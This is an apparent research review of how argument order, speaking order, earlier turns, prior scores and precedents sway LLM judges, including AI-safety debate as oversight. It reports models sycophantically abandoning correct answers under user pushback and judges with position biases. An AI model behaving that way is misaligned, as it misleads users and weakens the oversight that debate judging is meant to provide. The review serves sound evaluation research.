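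Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1 are not among the 12. Gemini's 13 flips split eight to five at both thinking budgets, and GPT-5.1's 20 flips at medium effort split 11 to nine. These judges may have favored the first side in some cases and the second in others, or their verdicts may have been unstable regardless of order.

### Order or noise?

To check whether random variation between runs could explain the changed verdicts, Suttle and Lillis ran the cases without any arguments and recorded how often each judge gave its most common answer. With the larger thinking budget, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 97% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 92%. They conclude that, for almost all the judges, reversing the order changed substantially more verdicts than random variation would.

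The comparison understates the noise, because two runs with a consistency of 97% disagree up to 5.8% of the time (2*p*(1 − *p*), with *p* = 0.97).

This is an upper limit because the 97% is an average over cases. Suppose a judge always gave the same answer in 14 of 15 cases and split 55 to 45 in the last. Its average consistency would still be 97%, but two runs would disagree only 3.3% of the time. For an average consistency of *p*, the average disagreement lies between 1 − *p* and 2*p*(1 − *p*).

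| Judge | Winner changed after reversal | Repeat noise implied by the runs without arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 18.1% | 3.0% to 5.8% |
| GPT-5.1, medium effort | 17.2% | 7.0% to 13.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger thinking budget | 11.2% | 8.0% to 14.7% |
| GPT-5.1, low effort | 13.8% | 11.0% to 19.6% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35.4% | 12.0% to 21.1% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal effort | 57.8% | 28.0% to 40.3% |
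| Magistral Small | 37.9% | 29.0% to 41.2% |

When the order was changed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict about three times as often as noise alone could explain. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1 at low effort changed theirs no more often than noise could explain. The same was true of Magistral Small, but its changes favored the second party 33 to 11, so order clearly affected it.

Fifteen of the 20 judges exceeded their upper limit, most by only a few points. With 116 pairs, a flip rate near 20% has a margin of error of about seven points. Only four judges exceeded the limit by a wide margin: Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger budget, Qwen3-32B with thinking, Mistral Small 3.2 and GPT-5 nano at minimal effort. Suttle and Lillis don't say how many times they ran each case without arguments. If they ran each only a few times, the most common answer will have looked more dominant than it was,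 and the true noise could exceed these ranges.

A bigger problem is that the control left out the arguments, so the noise in the real trials could be higher or lower than in the control. If a judge gives the same verdict every time from the facts alone, its verdicts may start to vary once it also reads a strong case for the other side. A judge whose verdicts vary on the facts alone may consistently favor one party if that party's advocate is much better.

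*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested the order of answer options by running each question 21 times in one order and 12 times in the other. All 33 answers were the same in 82.7% of the combinations of question and model, and the repeated runs could detect a preference of only 2.1 percentage points for the option listed first. By repeating each prompt a similar number of times in each order, with the arguments included, Suttle and Lillis could tell whether Gemini's and GPT-5.1's flips come from order effects that cancel out across cases.

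### Different winners from identical prompts

The American cases come from *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025), a study of how models' answers vary when the same prompt is repeated. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme summarized 500 federal appeals on which the judges had split. Each summary had three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of arguments for each side, so the prompts included the arguments that Suttle and Lillis's control left out. They changed the parties' names because the models had almost certainly seen the original opinions in training.

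Three models from 2024 each answered every question 20 times, with identical text and the temperature set to zero. A model counted as unstable on a question if even one of its 20 answers named a different winner. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. OpenAI's o1, which doesn't allow a temperature of zero, was unstable on 14 of the 50 questions it was given.

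These percentages are higher than the rates of repeat noise, because one odd answer in 20 is enough to make a question count. Two answers picked at random from such a question disagree 10% of the time if the 20 answers split 19 to one between the parties, and 53% of the time if they split ten to ten. GPT-4o's repeat noise was therefore between 4% and 23%, and Claude's between 1% and 6%.

The three models were mostly unstable on different questions. All three gave mixed answers on only 24 of the 500 questions, compared with about 12 expected if their instability had been unrelated. So the difficulty of a case explains only a little of the instability, and one model may answer a case consistently while another gives mixed answers.

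A legal expert found no unsound analysis in pairs of answers where the same model had reached opposite conclusions. In one free-speech case, the models struck down a restriction on commercial speech when they found that it went further than necessary, and otherwise upheld it.

### Reordering the steps of a problem

Logic and math problems make it easier to see when order causes a mistake, because the correct answer is known. The best-known early test is *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2024). Each logic problem consisted of facts about a person and rules in nonsense words, such as "If fum, then wozz." The model had to prove a conclusion using only valid steps. The order of the rules makes no logical difference, but a proof is easier to write when the rules appear in the order the proof uses them.

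On problems with 12 necessary rules and no irrelevant ones, GPT-4 Turbo solved 96.5% when the rules followed the order of the proof and between 76.0% and 84.5% in the other orders. Google's PaLM 2-L fell from 88.0% to 57.5% when the order was exactly reversed. The most common error was inventing a fact. Chen, Chi and colleagues explain that the models tended to use the rules in the order listed. When the next rule didn't yet apply, a model would sometimes make up the fact it required.

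Rearranging the statements in 220 school math problems lowered GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy from 94.1% to 85.0% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 67.3% to 51.8%. In one problem, a man withdraws $1,000 in 20-dollar bills, loses ten bills on the way home, spends half of the rest, triples his money and changes it into five-dollar bills, ending up with 240 of them. When the problem mentioned the lost bills last, a model subtracted them at the end and answered 290.

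These drops probably overstate the effect of an ordinary rearrangement. Chen, Chi and colleagues found candidates for rewriting by trying different orders until one made a model fail. Readers also tend to assume that a story tells events in the order they happened, so moving an event out of sequence makes a problem harder in a way that shuffling a list of rules doesn't.

Recent models are much less affected by reordering alone. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) described a line of up to 1,024 people in statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked about the relative positions of the two people at the ends. Reshuffling the statements and the list of names changed the accuracy of the GPT models by at most 1.4 percentage points. Changing the wording as well, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" became "Bob is behind Amy,"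 lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5.

The earlier result still stands, because Jiang and Zhai compared one random order with another, while the largest drops in 2024 came from comparing other orders with the order of the proof. A model can also answer their question from a single statement about the person at the front, because that person is never behind anyone. It then doesn't have to follow the chain, which may be why reshuffling made so little difference.

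As in the translation study, accuracy was similar even though many answers changed. GPT-5 mini scored 70.0% on the original problems and 72.0% on versions that were both reshuffled and reworded, but it got one version right and the other wrong on 32.9% of the pairs.

Reasoning before answering removed most of this inconsistency. With no reasoning, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer to both versions 79.2% of the time. At high reasoning effort, it did so 99.4% of the time for lines of up to 1,024 people. In a separate test with 2,048 people, which also presented the problems differently, agreement at high effort was only 67.0%.

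Models sometimes do better when the original order is changed. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) used puzzles that ask whether a set of conditions can all hold at once. The order of the conditions significantly affected performance on every type of puzzle, but on one type, shuffling helped. The suggested explanation is that shuffling broke up a misleading pattern among neighboring conditions. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025), reversing the premises made most models less likely to commit fallacies that a theory of human reasoning predicts.

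### Documents that contradict each other

In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) gave six small open models 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with one web page that supported the correct answer and one that contradicted it. Reversing the order of the pages changed an average of 18.6% of the answers, with a range of 11.4% to 25.2% across models.

Random variation between repeated runs can't explain these changes. Han and colleagues compared the probabilities each model assigned to "yes" and "no" as its next word and took the more likely one as its answer. The models didn't write replies, so no words were chosen at random.

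All six models were more accurate when the correct page came first, although the difference for Qwen3.5-9B was small enough to be due to chance. Average accuracy was 82.5% with the correct page first, 71.4% with the incorrect page first, and 82.4% with no pages. So when the incorrect page came first, the models did worse on average than with no pages, even though one of the two pages contained the right answer.

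By the same figures, the models sided on average with whichever page came first in about 15% of the pairs and with whichever came last in about 4%. In the remaining 81%, the order didn't change the answer.

Even a model's confident answers could flip when the order of the pages changed. One question was whether exercise can lower cholesterol. One page recommended exercise for improving cholesterol numbers, and the other claimed that exercise doesn't lower cholesterol directly. Qwen3-8B answered "yes" with a probability of almost 100% in one order and "no" with a probability of almost 100% in the other.

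Other studies disagree about which position has more influence:

| Study | What the model read | What had more influence |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | A correct and an incorrect web page | The page shown first |
| *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* | Documents for and against the model's belief | The evidence shown first |
| *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* | A claim by a user and a claim in a document | The claim just before the question |
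| *When Text and Numbers Disagree* | Text and numbers in conflict | In general, the source shown later |

In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), models were less likely to abandon a belief when the confirming evidence came first. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026), models relied more on whichever claim came last. In one test in *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026), models had to follow the newer of two sources. They were generally more accurate when the newer source also came later in the prompt, though the Gemma models did well in either order.

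The position of the question might explain part of the disagreement. Han and colleagues put the question before the documents, so their models already had it when they processed each page. In the experiment with users and documents, the question came after the claims. The two studies also differ in their models and materials, so testing this explanation would require an experiment that changes only the question's position.

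Some models are less sensitive to the order of evidence than others. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that putting correct evidence before conflicting evidence noticeably helped vulnerable models such as Qwen3-8B. Order generally made less difference for reasoning models, and OpenAI's o3-mini was the most stable.

### Evidence that arrives one piece at a time

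*Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) gave models evidence about a patient in stages, as a doctor usually receives it, and let them make a diagnosis before all the results were in. Rearranging the evidence that came before a fixed point in each case changed the final outcome in 29.0% to 52.9% of comparisons, depending on the model.

Those figures reflect both the order of the evidence and how much of it the model received, because a model could stop early and commit to a diagnosis. A fairer test of order uses only the pairs in which the model reached the fixed point both times and so received the same evidence. The final outcomes differed in 6.2% to 20.6% of those pairs, excluding Qwen3-8B, which usually stopped too soon to be compared.

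At the fixed point, these models gave the possible diagnoses very similar probabilities in both orders, and the evidence after that point was the same. The differences in diagnosis must therefore have come from the small remaining differences in probability, from how the models handled the later evidence, or from random variation between runs. So even the lower range is an upper limit on how often order alone changed the diagnosis.

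### When there is no correct answer

A flip on a yes-or-no health question means that one of the two answers is wrong, but both verdicts in a split appeal may be defensible. The flips that Suttle and Lillis found therefore don't show that the AI judges were wrong in law. They do show that something other than the facts, the law and the arguments decided who won, which is unfair to the loser even if either verdict would have been acceptable.

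More reasoning also seems to help less on these questions. It made GPT-5.4 almost perfectly consistent on questions about people standing in a line, which have a single answer that careful work can reach. In the appeals, the configuration with more reasoning flipped more often than the one with less in seven of the ten pairs and less often in two. Most of these differences are small enough to be chance, but they are no evidence that more reasoning made the verdicts steadier. The main exception was GPT-5 nano, whose flip rate fell from 57.8% at minimal effort to 31.0% at medium effort.

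Suttle and Lillis moved whole arguments, so their results don't show whether rearranging the points within one argument or a list of pros and cons would change the verdict. A test could adapt the design of *On Psychology of AI* (2025), which presented ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with two candidates who had identical characteristics listed in different orders. The experimenter would list the same considerations for a contested decision in several orders and run each version many times. If one option won more often when its advantages came first, the difference would measure the effect of order, even if no one knew which option was right.

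## Does speaking first help in a debate put before a judge?

There is little evidence that speaking first helps a debater persuade an AI judge. Many AI judges favor one position in a debate, but it can be either the first or the second. The clearest advantage for the first speaker comes from debates with no judge, where the debaters settle the answer by majority vote. In a 2026 experiment, human judges were right much more often when the truthful side spoke first, but each story was always debated in the same order, so differences between the stories may explain the gap.

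### Supervision by debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a less informed judge decides which answer is right. A judge who cannot find the answer alone may still be able to tell which case withstands criticism. Developers could then train the debaters by rewarding them for winning. This works only if the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. If the judge also favors whoever speaks first, some debaters will be rewarded for speaking first.

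*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted, which software checked against the text. After three rounds, AI judges chose the correct answer from two options 76% of the time and human judges 88%. Without any help, AI judges scored 48% and human judges 60%. Debate also beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge questions it. With consultancy, AI judges scored 54% and human judges 78%.

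### What "first" can mean

Suppose two models debate why a bridge collapsed, and one blames rust while the other blames overloading. They can speak in sequence, so that the second reads the first's speech before replying, or simultaneously, so that each writes its speech without seeing the other's for that round. With simultaneous turns, neither model speaks first, but the judge still reads one speech before the other. The question the judge answers also lists one cause before the other, and the cause listed first need not be the one argued in the first speech.

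Each of these choices could affect the verdict differently. A judge might favor the cause listed first, no matter who speaks first. When the advocates take turns, the second speaker can answer the other side's final speech, but the first speaker can't reply to the second's. Suttle and Lillis avoided that imbalance by having their advocates write independently. However, debate experiments often change several kinds of order at once.

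### The same debate twice, or two debates

Khan and colleagues used simultaneous turns and had the AI judges read every debate twice, the second time with the debaters swapped. Neither debater had seen the other's speech from the same round, so the speeches still made sense in the new order. The swap also moved the labels A and B, so some of its effect could be label bias.

Swapping the debaters' positions could greatly change a judge's accuracy. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the strongest position bias, while GPT-4-Turbo's was about as small as the human judges'. GPT-4-Base, which was not trained to act as an assistant, always chose answer A.

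Khan and colleagues expected GPT-4-Turbo to have low confidence whenever swapping the order changed its verdict. Its confidence was lower on average in those cases, but it was above 98% in 25% of cases, apparently counting only the reversals. A judge's stated confidence therefore doesn't reliably show whether its verdict depends on the order.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran debates on nine sets of questions covering reading, math, logic, science and images. They also reversed the order of the answers and the debaters, and had the models write a new debate for the reversed order. Using both orders instead of one didn't significantly change the judges' average accuracy. But the judges often favored one position, more so in debates than in the other formats.

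These results are easier to reconcile given where each team put the correct answer when it used only one order. Kenton and colleagues report that Khan's team told them privately that it always put the correct answer first. A judge that always picks the first answer would score 100% on that test, and 50% after the experimenters added the swapped debates. Kenton and colleagues put the correct answer first or second at random, so the same judge would score about 50% with one order and 50% with both. Adding the swapped debates would therefore have barely changed their average, however biased the judges were.

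The two designs also measure different things. Khan and colleagues' swap changes only how the judge reads a fixed set of speeches. A new debate changes the speeches as well, so a different side may win just because the debaters argued better or worse the second time.

Kenton and colleagues also compared simultaneous and sequential turns. They thought the second speaker might gain from answering the first speaker's last argument, but they found no significant difference between the two formats and concluded that the asymmetry was unimportant. If they compared accuracy, as in their other tests, their result doesn't support that conclusion. A judge who is right 80% of the time when the truthful debater speaks second and 60% when it speaks first averages 70% across the two orders, the same as a judge who is right 70% of the time in either order. An experimenter has to count how often each speaker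 wins to detect an advantage for the second.

### Proposers and critics

Both of these studies used models that are now more than two years old, and newer debates don't always have two interchangeable sides. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a proposer and a critic. The proposer solves a programming problem or an abstract grid puzzle and defends its answer. The critic reads the answer and agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model then judges whether the answer is correct.

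The proposer and the critic write their speeches simultaneously, but Elasky and colleagues always put the proposer's answer before the critic's opinion of it in their main experiments. Reversing the order would be awkward, because the judge would read a criticism of an answer it hadn't seen yet.

Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three of the five debater-judge pairings, and made no clear difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognizing correct answers and recognizing incorrect ones. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges reached the same verdict with and without the rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time, so having the last word in the rebuttals can't have mattered much.

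The benefit came from the critic's opening statement. After reading it, the judges in the successful pairings did about as well as the critic itself. A judge that sided with whatever it read last would also end up following the critic, so a recency effect could have contributed, given the fixed order. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts of debates that these judges had decided correctly and found that the judges had checked the answer themselves in 91% to 100% of them.

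### Reversing the speakers

*Debate-to-Detect* (Han, Zheng and Tang, 2025) directly tests speaking order in a system for detecting fake news. One team of AI debaters argues that a news story is real, and another argues that it is fake. The team defending the story normally opens. After the debate, one AI judge writes a neutral summary, and five others each divide seven points between the teams on a single criterion, such as factual accuracy or clarity. The 35 points can't split evenly, so one team always wins. GPT-4o played every role.

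Han, Zheng and Tang reversed the speaking order in debates about 100 real stories and 100 fake ones, which changed 12 of the 200 verdicts (6%). In a separate test, they kept the original order but renamed the teams from "Affirmative" and "Negative" to "Supporter" and "Skeptic", which changed nine verdicts (4.5%). In all 21 cases, the score moved by five points or less.

They conclude that the system is robust to both changes. But they don't report how often verdicts change when the same debate is rerun, and the debaters wrote at a temperature of 0.7, so some verdicts would probably have changed even with the same speaking order. Speaking order may therefore have had almost no effect. Even if it caused all 12 changes, it altered only about one verdict in 17. The counts also don't show whether the changes favored the team that spoke first.

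### When the debaters vote

Speaking order had a much larger effect in debates without a judge. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) had three models discuss multiple-choice questions for four rounds and then decide by majority vote. Two were copies of a weaker model, and the third was stronger. Xu and colleagues tested ten combinations of models on 798 questions, once with the strong model speaking first and once with it speaking last.

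The strong model's influence is the share of questions on which the group chose its answer, out of those that it and the weaker model answered differently on their own. This share leaves out cases where the group chose an answer that neither model had given.

| | Strong model speaks last | Strong model speaks first |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model's influence | 58.8% | 79.8% |
| Accuracy of the group's answer | 66.4% | 68.8% |

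Speaking first raised the strong model's influence by 21 points but the group's accuracy by only 2.3 points. About 45% of the questions counted toward the measure of influence, so speaking first moved the group to the strong model's answer on a net of about 9% of all questions. Many of those changes presumably replaced one wrong answer with another, or a right answer with a wrong one. In either order, the group did better than the strong model alone, which scored 62.3%.

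The first speaker probably has influence because it is the only one to answer without first reading another answer. When the strong model speaks last, it also faces two copies of the same model, which will often agree with each other. The 21 points therefore combine the effect of speaking late with the effect of being outnumbered.

Telling the strong model to be less agreeable raised its influence by 9.6 points when it spoke last, recovering almost half of what it had lost. Telling it to be more agreeable lowered its influence by 11.1 points. The strong model's agreeableness therefore seems to explain part of the effect of speaking order. A separate judge doesn't face the same pressure to agree, because it has no earlier answer to abandon and reads the debate only after it is over.

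Later speakers can have the advantage when the speeches don't depend on each other. Xu and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Zhang and colleagues rearranged opinions that models had written independently, and the opinions placed later had more influence on the outcome. Speaking early can therefore help a model shape what the others say, even if a model reading finished statements gives more weight to later ones.

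### Human judges

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge debates about four detective stories. Two AI debaters each accused a different suspect, only one of whom was guilty. Each of the 369 participants read one debate, but not the story, and chose which suspect they thought was guilty. A correct choice earned an extra 50 cents.

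| | Correct when the truthful side spoke first | Correct when it spoke second |
|---|---|---|
| All 369 participants | 63% | 41% |
| The 72 who read an unaltered debate | 75% | 32% |

The other 297 participants read debates in which Liu and colleagues had deliberately made one side's rhetoric more manipulative.

The gap may come from differences between the stories rather than a large advantage for the first speaker. The truthful side always spoke first in the stories about a missing quarterback and a diamond necklace, and always second in the ones about a missing briefcase and a school trophy. If the evidence against the real culprit was more convincing in the first two, people would have done better on them whichever side spoke first.

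Liu and colleagues argue that they avoided confounding by having the truthful side speak first in two stories and second in the other two. That prevents a preference for the first speaker from raising or lowering overall accuracy, but it doesn't separate the effect of order from differences between the stories. They report that a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries, but that calculation treats the 369 participants as independent tests of order when there were only four stories. The two easiest stories would both be in the truthful-first group by chance one time in six, because there are six ways to choose two stories out of four.

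AI judges showed no such gap on the same debates. Liu and colleagues had six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge the four unaltered debates. In the published verdicts, the models were right 5 times out of 12 when the truthful side spoke first and 8 times out of 12 when it spoke second. If the first two stories were easier for everyone, the models should have done better on them too. But 24 verdicts are too few to settle the question, and the models may have had position biases of their own.

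Khan and colleagues found little position bias in people who judged debates, which is also some reason to doubt that order alone explains a gap of 22 points. Showing each of Liu and colleagues' debates in both orders would be a much better test. Their speeches are well suited to it because the debaters wrote their opening statements and first arguments without responding to each other, and their rebuttals addressed a fixed version of the opposing case.

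The manipulative rhetoric separately shifted verdicts toward the side that used it, by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). That side repeatedly tied its case back to its opening account, wrote at greater length, used logical fallacies or adopted technical jargon. Liu and colleagues had kept only manipulations that moved at least one of the six AI judges toward the side using them and none away from it, so less carefully selected rhetoric might have a smaller effect.

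Differences between the stories can't explain this result, because Liu and colleagues applied the manipulative rhetoric to each side of every story in turn. Participants chose the first speaker's suspect 66.9% of the time when the first speaker used the rhetoric and 49.7% when the second speaker did. Half the difference is the 8.6-point effect of manipulation. The average, 58.3%, is how often participants sided with the first speaker overall, and only that preference could be due to the choice of stories.

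## Do earlier turns and earlier cases change a later judgment?

Earlier turns and cases often change an AI judge's verdict, but not always toward what came before. Some models stick to an answer more firmly when they can see that it was theirs, and others abandon it more easily. Past decisions on similar cases pull a new decision toward them, while the facts of those cases can push it the other way. Some of this influence is legitimate, because an objection can be right and a precedent can apply.

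### A rival answer or a reply

A model judging two conflicting arguments can read both together and choose between them, as in the appeals and most of the debates described earlier, or it can answer first and then receive the counterargument as a user's reply. The second arrangement adds two possible influences besides order. The model might keep its answer because it has already committed to it, or change it because the user seems to disagree. Researchers call the tendency to go along with a user sycophancy.

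Suttle and Lillis compared two versions of a one-sided trial. Each judge first decided an appeal using only the facts and the legal question. It then received an argument that GPT-5.1 had written for the party it had ruled against. In one version, the new prompt left out the judge's earlier decision. In the other, the prompt was a conversation that contained the earlier decision, with the argument as the user's reply.

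| Judge | Changed its verdict: argument alone | Changed its verdict: own earlier answer plus argument |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, without thinking | 29% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 11% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger thinking budget | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, medium effort | 17% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1, low effort | 19% | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B, with thinking | 93% | 69% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal effort | 82% | 77% |

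Suttle and Lillis expected the earlier answer to act as an anchor, keeping later judgments close to it. As expected, the GPT models and the larger open models changed their verdicts less often when shown their earlier answers, but all four Claude configurations changed theirs more often, by 31 to 59 percentage points.

Repeat noise alone could account for GPT-5.1's 19% at low effort, so the argument may have had little effect. The 6% is below the lowest noise estimate, 11%, which suggests that seeing its earlier answer made the model more consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 55% is far too high to be noise.

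Anchoring therefore can't be a general explanation of how an earlier answer affects a later one, since it would have kept Claude from changing its judgment too. Suttle and Lillis attribute Claude's result to sycophancy from training models to be helpful. That is plausible, but the conversation both added the earlier answer and presented the argument as a user's objection, so the trial can't show which of the two changed Claude's judgment.

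In the one-sided trial, GPT-5 nano at minimal effort switched its ruling in about four fifths of cases when it read only the side it had ruled against. This also supports the earlier explanation that the model looked independent only because it struggled to tell strong arguments from weak ones.

### Rebuttals in conversation

*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tests the two arrangements more closely. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine and logic and explained their reasoning. Kim and Khashabi paired each model's answer with a conflicting one from another model, so that one of the two was right. About half the time, it was the model's own.

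In the conversation condition, the model received the other model's answer and full reasoning as the user's next message. In the side-by-side condition, it saw the question and both answers in one prompt and picked the one it judged more accurate. The models adopted the other model's answer 56.1% of the time in conversation and 43.6% side by side. The difference was largest for Llama 3.3 70B (86.0% and 56.5%), while GPT-4o mini adopted the other answer more often side by side (37.6% and 46.1%). If the model's own answer always came first in the side-by-side prompt, as Kim and Khashabi's description suggests, position bias could account for part of the difference.

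Giving way is not always a mistake, so it helps to separate the two kinds of change:

| Average over the eight models | In conversation | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up a right answer for a wrong one | 45.2% | 31.1% |
| Gave up a wrong answer for a right one | 66.4% | 55.7% |

The conversation produced more mistakes but also more corrections. If half of the first answers were right, final accuracy would be about 61% in conversation and 62% side by side. The arrangement therefore greatly affected how often the models changed their answers but had very little effect on how often they ended up right.

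The wording of the user's reply affected the models' answers more than the reasoning in it. When the user wrote only that the answer "should be" a particular letter, the models adopted that answer 84.5% of the time and abandoned 75.7% of their correct answers. When a neutral message gave the rival answer without any reasoning, they adopted it only 24.1% of the time. But the neutral message also included a request to consider their earlier analysis, so tone alone may not explain the gap.

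### What a single flip rate conceals

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* breaks this kind of result into parts. Each test replays a question, an answer already given and one line from a user, then asks the model to answer again. A control removes only the user's line to measure how often the model changes its answer when nobody objects.

In tests of ten models on 240 short moral stories, how much a model was swayed by a user stating the opposite opinion was almost unrelated to how much it was swayed by a user merely disputing its answer (average rank correlation −0.01). A fairly confident opposing opinion raised the rate at which GPT-5 mini changed its answer by 38.1 percentage points, while a mild challenge raised it by only 4.7. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13.1 and 21.7 points. GPT-5 mini would therefore look much more sycophantic than Claude Haiku 4.5 on a benchmark that used only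 opinions, and much less sycophantic on one that used only challenges.

A flip rate also depends on whether the earlier answer was typical of the model. Suppose a model calls an act wrong in 80% of fresh runs, but the conversation contains one of the other 20%. If the second answer were independent of the first, it would differ 80% of the time without any pressure. When the conversation contained a model's less common answer, an opposing opinion moved nine of the ten models back toward their usual answer by 32.5 to 76.8 points more than the control. This happened almost regardless of what the user's line said, so much of the movement was a return to the model's usual view rather than deference to the user.

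Models tend to stick to earlier answers when nobody objects. When the researchers planted a model's less common verdict in the conversation, the model departed from it only 53% as often as when it answered afresh. Adding written reasons lowered that to between 37% and 40%. But when a user stated the opposite opinion, written reasons for the model's usual verdict reduced the effect of that opinion by an average of only 3.1 points compared with the verdict alone.

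The paper also used arithmetic problems, where a changed answer can be right or wrong. Under pressure, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. A flip rate counts both the same way.

### Unrelated cases in the same conversation

An earlier case is a precedent if it was decided under the same rules and resembles the new case in the ways that matter under those rules. Because like cases should be treated alike, a judge has a reason to follow a precedent and may be right to change its verdict after reading one. An unrelated case gives no such reason. For example, rejecting ten badly written programs doesn't make the eleventh any worse, so if those rejections change the judge's verdict on the eleventh, the change is contamination.

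Developers often save money by having a model judge many items in one conversation, so contamination is a practical concern. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tested 12 models on three yes-or-no questions: whether code was ready for production, whether a forum comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. The models judged each item both in a fresh conversation and after 5 to 50 earlier judgments, which were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly split.

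In 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history, the most common answer over ten runs differed from the most common answer in a fresh conversation. Some of these changes are noise, because ten runs on a close item can produce a different majority by chance.

Temkit reports that earlier judgments generally push models toward "no", but its results don't consistently show this. The paper defines its bias score as positive when a model moves toward the answer that dominated the history, so the negative score after mostly "no" histories means fewer "no" answers. In a separate test on code, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B also became more likely to begin with "Yes", whichever answer dominated the history. The data support the claim that earlier judgments change some verdicts, but not a general claim about the direction of the change.

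In tests with the same two small models, five lopsided judgments had about the same effect at the start of a 50-turn conversation, at the end or spread throughout, so the effect doesn't look like primacy or recency. Across all the models, five earlier turns had about as much effect as 50. The content of the turns mattered more. Fifty evenly split judgments shifted GPT-4.1 Nano's answers by 30 percentage points on average, while 50 factual questions, such as the capital of France, shifted them by 5, which could be chance.

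Temkit also had three models judge 21 items in one conversation, sorted from clearly good to clearly bad. The share of "no" answers rose from 7% at the start to 100%. Temkit takes this as a sign that the models' own answers were biasing them, but any competent judge would say "no" more often as the items got worse. Compared with judgments made in fresh conversations, the sorted batch showed no significant overall bias, while a batch that mixed good and bad items did.

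### An earlier score for the same text

A score from an earlier judge is harder to classify, because it could be real evidence about a text's quality. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, removed that possibility by choosing the scores at random. Eight judges rated 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring criteria. In another, it also identified the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a prior score between 0 and 3.99, without disclosing that the score was random.

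With this information added, seven of the eight judges gave clearly lower scores to the same texts. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama 3.1 8B's barely changed. Claude's pass rate dropped by 22.3 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14.4.

It is less clear whether the judges were anchoring on the number itself. If they were, a prior score of 1.0 should have lowered the new score more than a prior score of 3.9. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average fell from 5.00 to 4.36, and it made almost no difference how high or low the prior score was. But on one summary, its new score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the prior score.

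The judges may also have reacted to the news that an earlier attempt had failed. Calling the creative piece a revision, without giving any score, lowered GPT-4.1's average to 4.80. Every prior score was below the pass mark, so the experiment didn't test whether a high prior score would have raised the new one.

Kapetanovic and colleagues found a similar effect when GPT-4.1 sorted messages from a company's compliance system into three categories. An earlier classifier had mislabeled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it saw no earlier label, but only 11.3% when the prompt included the wrong label and said that this was another attempt. On 219 messages that the classifier had labeled correctly, showing GPT-4.1 a randomly chosen wrong label lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. A second check is therefore less useful if the model can see the result of the first.

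### Past cases shown as precedents

Some systems retrieve past decisions to help a model apply a policy consistently. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) separated the facts of a past case from its recorded decision. They wrote requests under nine paraphrased public policies, such as refund rules and warranties, and kept 65 that were close calls for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

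In one request, a customer wants a refund for a game bought nine days ago and played for three hours, because an update removed a mode that the store had advertised. The policy guarantees refunds within 14 days and under two hours of play, and leaves other requests to discretion. DeepSeek also saw three past cases that were close copies of the request but had weaker claims, including one for an in-game purchase that the policy excludes. It approved the new request in none of six runs when all three cases were marked as denied, and in all six when the same cases were marked as approved.

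Across the 65 requests, DeepSeek's approval rate was 55.1% without past cases. With them, it depended on both parts:

| Recorded decision | Facts of the past cases supported approval | Facts of the past cases supported denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

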